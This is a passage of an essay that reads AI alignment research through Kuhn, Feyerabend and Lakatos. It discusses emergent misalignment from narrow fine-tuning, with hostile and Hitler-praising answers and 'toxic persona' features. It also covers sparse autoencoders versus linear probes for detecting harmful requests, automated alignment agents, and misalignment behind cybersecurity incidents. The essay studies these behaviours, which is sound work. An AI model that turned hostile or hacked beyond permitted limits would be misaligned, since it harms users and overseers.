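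Before publishing, the team showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Boing Boing (2025) quotes the team's summary that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Asking before publication reduced the risk of hindsight bias, because people who already know a result tend to think they expected it. The survey is also unusually direct evidence that researchers in a field shared an expectation before a result contradicted it.

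This discovery fits Kuhn's account well. Like Röntgen, Betley and Sztyber noticed something odd because they knew how their equipment normally behaved. Feyerabend would point to the napalm recipe. Asking for dangerous instructions is an obvious way to check a model's safety, and this model passed, much as oxygen passed the chemists' standard test as ordinary air. An odd question from a project on a different subject revealed the problem. But Feyerabend can't credit a rival theory with the discovery, because the people surveyed hadn't expected it either, and many of them work on misaligned AI. The first step is therefore best described as an accident.

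Competing explanations became important afterwards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. Rewarding a model for wrong answers also produced misalignment, even though a reward carries far less information than a written example. The team compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning and found one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

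Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from human writing, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the nasty ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

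*Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences, with no malicious content, led to 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones, or 5.9 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in an earlier experiment with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews experiments by other researchers in which removing a persona direction throughout a light form of fine-tuning cut misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, while removing a random direction hardly helped. But steering a full fine-tuning run away from the persona raised misalignment from about 24 to about 51 per cent. The persona explanation may hold for one training method and not another.

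Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suppressed the misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery that depended largely on the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make a model misaligned and then aligned again. This does not prove that the OpenAI result has the same cause, but it is a reason to check before relying on that result.

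Rates of emergent misalignment are hard to compare across studies. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, on 168 questions asked eight times each. Many earlier studies used fewer than ten questions, and the result also depends on which model grades the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore tested eight open models and thirteen training sets in the same way, with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways.

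Domingues and colleagues count three families of explanation, in which the cause is a latent persona, the intention implied by the training data, or the training process itself. Each rests on experiments with different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them against one another. The research on brain injury had the same problem. Here a group doing the careful measurement that Kuhn valued has built what researchers need to find a theory's faults by testing it against its rivals, as Feyerabend wanted.

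### Sparse autoencoders and a simpler method

Wang and colleagues found the feature using a sparse autoencoder, the main tool of sparse dictionary learning, which interpretability researchers adopted after 2022. At each step, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hope that each pattern matches a concept people can understand. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing basic research on them.

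In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested whether the tool was useful. Nobody has a list of a model's true features, so they could not check the dictionary directly. Instead, they tried it on a practical task, detecting requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised by tricks that were not in the detector's training data. They compared it with a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the model's internal state, then adds up the weighted numbers.

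The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector that used a single feature from the sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. With about twenty features it fitted them well but did clearly worse on the new tricks. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the internal state, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

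The team found one clear use for the tool. It revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, which a detector might have relied on by mistake. Removing these differences probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could spot such problems about as well. Two of these researchers also worked on the DeepMind report, so the studies are not fully independent.

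Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They based this on their own result and on disappointing results that other groups had reported on related tasks. They planned to work on comparing models before and after training, on models built to show deception, and on models that reason at length. Later evidence has mostly supported their doubts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data with known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them.

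The team resembles the scientists Kuhn describes, since it had put years into the method, knew its faults in detail and lost confidence as failures piled up. But Kuhn held that scientists do not leave a paradigm until they have another, and this team cut back its work on the method without a replacement. It kept the method for occasional use, so Kuhn might say that it had moved to a different puzzle within the same paradigm.

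Feyerabend's reading seems better here. Researchers had been improving sparse autoencoders by measures internal to the method, such as how accurately a few features could reconstruct the original numbers. Those measures could keep improving while the tool remained useless for detecting harmful intent. Without the linear probe, the team could also have blamed the model, supposing it contained no clear signal of harmful intent, but the probe found one. The probe was a rival tool rather than a rival theory, and it was simpler than the method it beat, so nobody had to spend decades developing it.

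Lakatos would have warned against a final verdict. Smith and colleagues predicted that sparse autoencoders might still help people investigate mysterious behaviour in a model, and within months Wang and colleagues used one to find the toxic persona. This is a success for the method, but to judge it fairly, we would need to know whether a simpler method could have found the same thing.

### Ten puzzles for automated researchers

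In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study in which AI agents carried out alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked ten known failures of language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes, inventing facts and leaking private information. For each failure they chose three to five benchmarks, mostly from published work, and a small open model with room to improve. Five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked for up to 48 hours, searching the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results.

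The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that achieved 80 per cent on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero overall. The best methods achieved between 26 and 96 per cent. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

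Anthropic's comparison of its agents with people is less impressive than it looks. The agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and ideas from experienced researchers closed 20 per cent, but the agents' figure is for the best of many attempts, while the researchers' is an average over six people. By Anthropic's account, the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. The researchers also had at most eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing its score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct contest.

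Anthropic also reports that the methods did not harm the models' general abilities, but its check could miss a drop of 11 points or more on an ability test. The winning methods lowered the models' scores for following precise instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops might be chance, but it is hard to attribute all ten to chance.

The agents' work is very close to puzzle-solving in Kuhn's sense. Each problem had a recognised measure of success and strict rules against copying answers from a stronger model or training on the benchmarks. A failure counted against the method, not the benchmark. The agents also relied on earlier solutions as examples, as Kuhn's specialists do. For the problem of models agreeing with users' mistakes, 98 per cent of the agents' proposals used one published technique, which trains a model on its own better answers.

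Chen and colleagues chose puzzles about failures that researchers had already studied widely, with benchmarks that could measure progress, and checked the benchmarks by hand. They deliberately left out problems whose solutions people cannot easily judge. These choices made the experiment possible, but its success therefore does not show that agents can decide what is worth working on. Thirty runs that began from a human researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that chose their own direction, but all sixty were trying to solve problems that people had set.

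On the most favourable reading of Kuhn, work within one paradigm can find limits as well as solutions. Chen and colleagues found that when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. This is useful to know about a common way of doing alignment research, and they learned it through ordinary, systematic variation of the experiment.

Feyerabend would object that the agents had no way to question a benchmark. If a test of deception really measured something else, they would have become very good at improving the wrong thing. He could also point to an extra experiment in which agents could pursue only unusual proposals, and the resulting methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the target benchmarks. In a separate, open-ended audit, the unusual method for reducing power-seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the unusual method for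 reducing agreement with users' mistakes did worse. One would expect such mixed results from rivals that nobody has selected for their promise.

### What the four episodes cannot show

These episodes are a poor sample because they include only flaws that somebody noticed or failures that somebody measured. If Feyerabend is right that fields miss some flaws because they lack a rival, those flaws will be missing from any such list. Sorting the episodes also takes judgement. A reader who counts the linear probe as an ordinary tool of the field would move the third episode from Feyerabend's side to Kuhn's.

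It is also unclear from these episodes how long each discovery would have taken by another route. The problems with sparse autoencoders would probably have come to light soon anyway, since several groups published negative results at about the same time. Nobody can say how long the insecure-code finding would have taken, because it depended on one researcher asking an unusual question.

These cases are weakest as evidence about failures that appear only in more capable systems. In every case, people could recognise the failure. The coin was visibly in the wrong place, the hostile answers were obviously hostile, and the requests and benchmarks came with labels. A linear probe needs examples of what it is meant to detect, so it cannot be trained on a failure that nobody has seen. Fixing the CoinRun failure required knowing that the coin's position mattered. If people could not judge a system's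 work, they might not know what to vary.

Chen and colleagues describe the same gap in their own study. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to measure, but they could become dangerous in a stronger one. Others may show up only when an agent works for days. Their most ambitious test had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is only slightly more capable (158 against 156 on the index they used). The trained model reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 for the released version, but the test covered the same ten known failures.

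Emergent misalignment slightly supports the hope that failures appear early in milder forms. After Betley's team found it in GPT-4o, other researchers produced it in much smaller open models. The weakness was therefore present in less capable systems, but people recognised it there only after seeing it in a stronger one. This is a reason to study weaker systems closely, but it doesn't show that doing so will give a warning in time.

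In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no solution within the permitted limits, but it still finds the most worrying behaviours hard to identify before release. Neither specialists working within an approach nor people with a rival one had given the warning. The company learned of the problem from the incidents, and learning this way is possible only when the damage is small enough to recover from.
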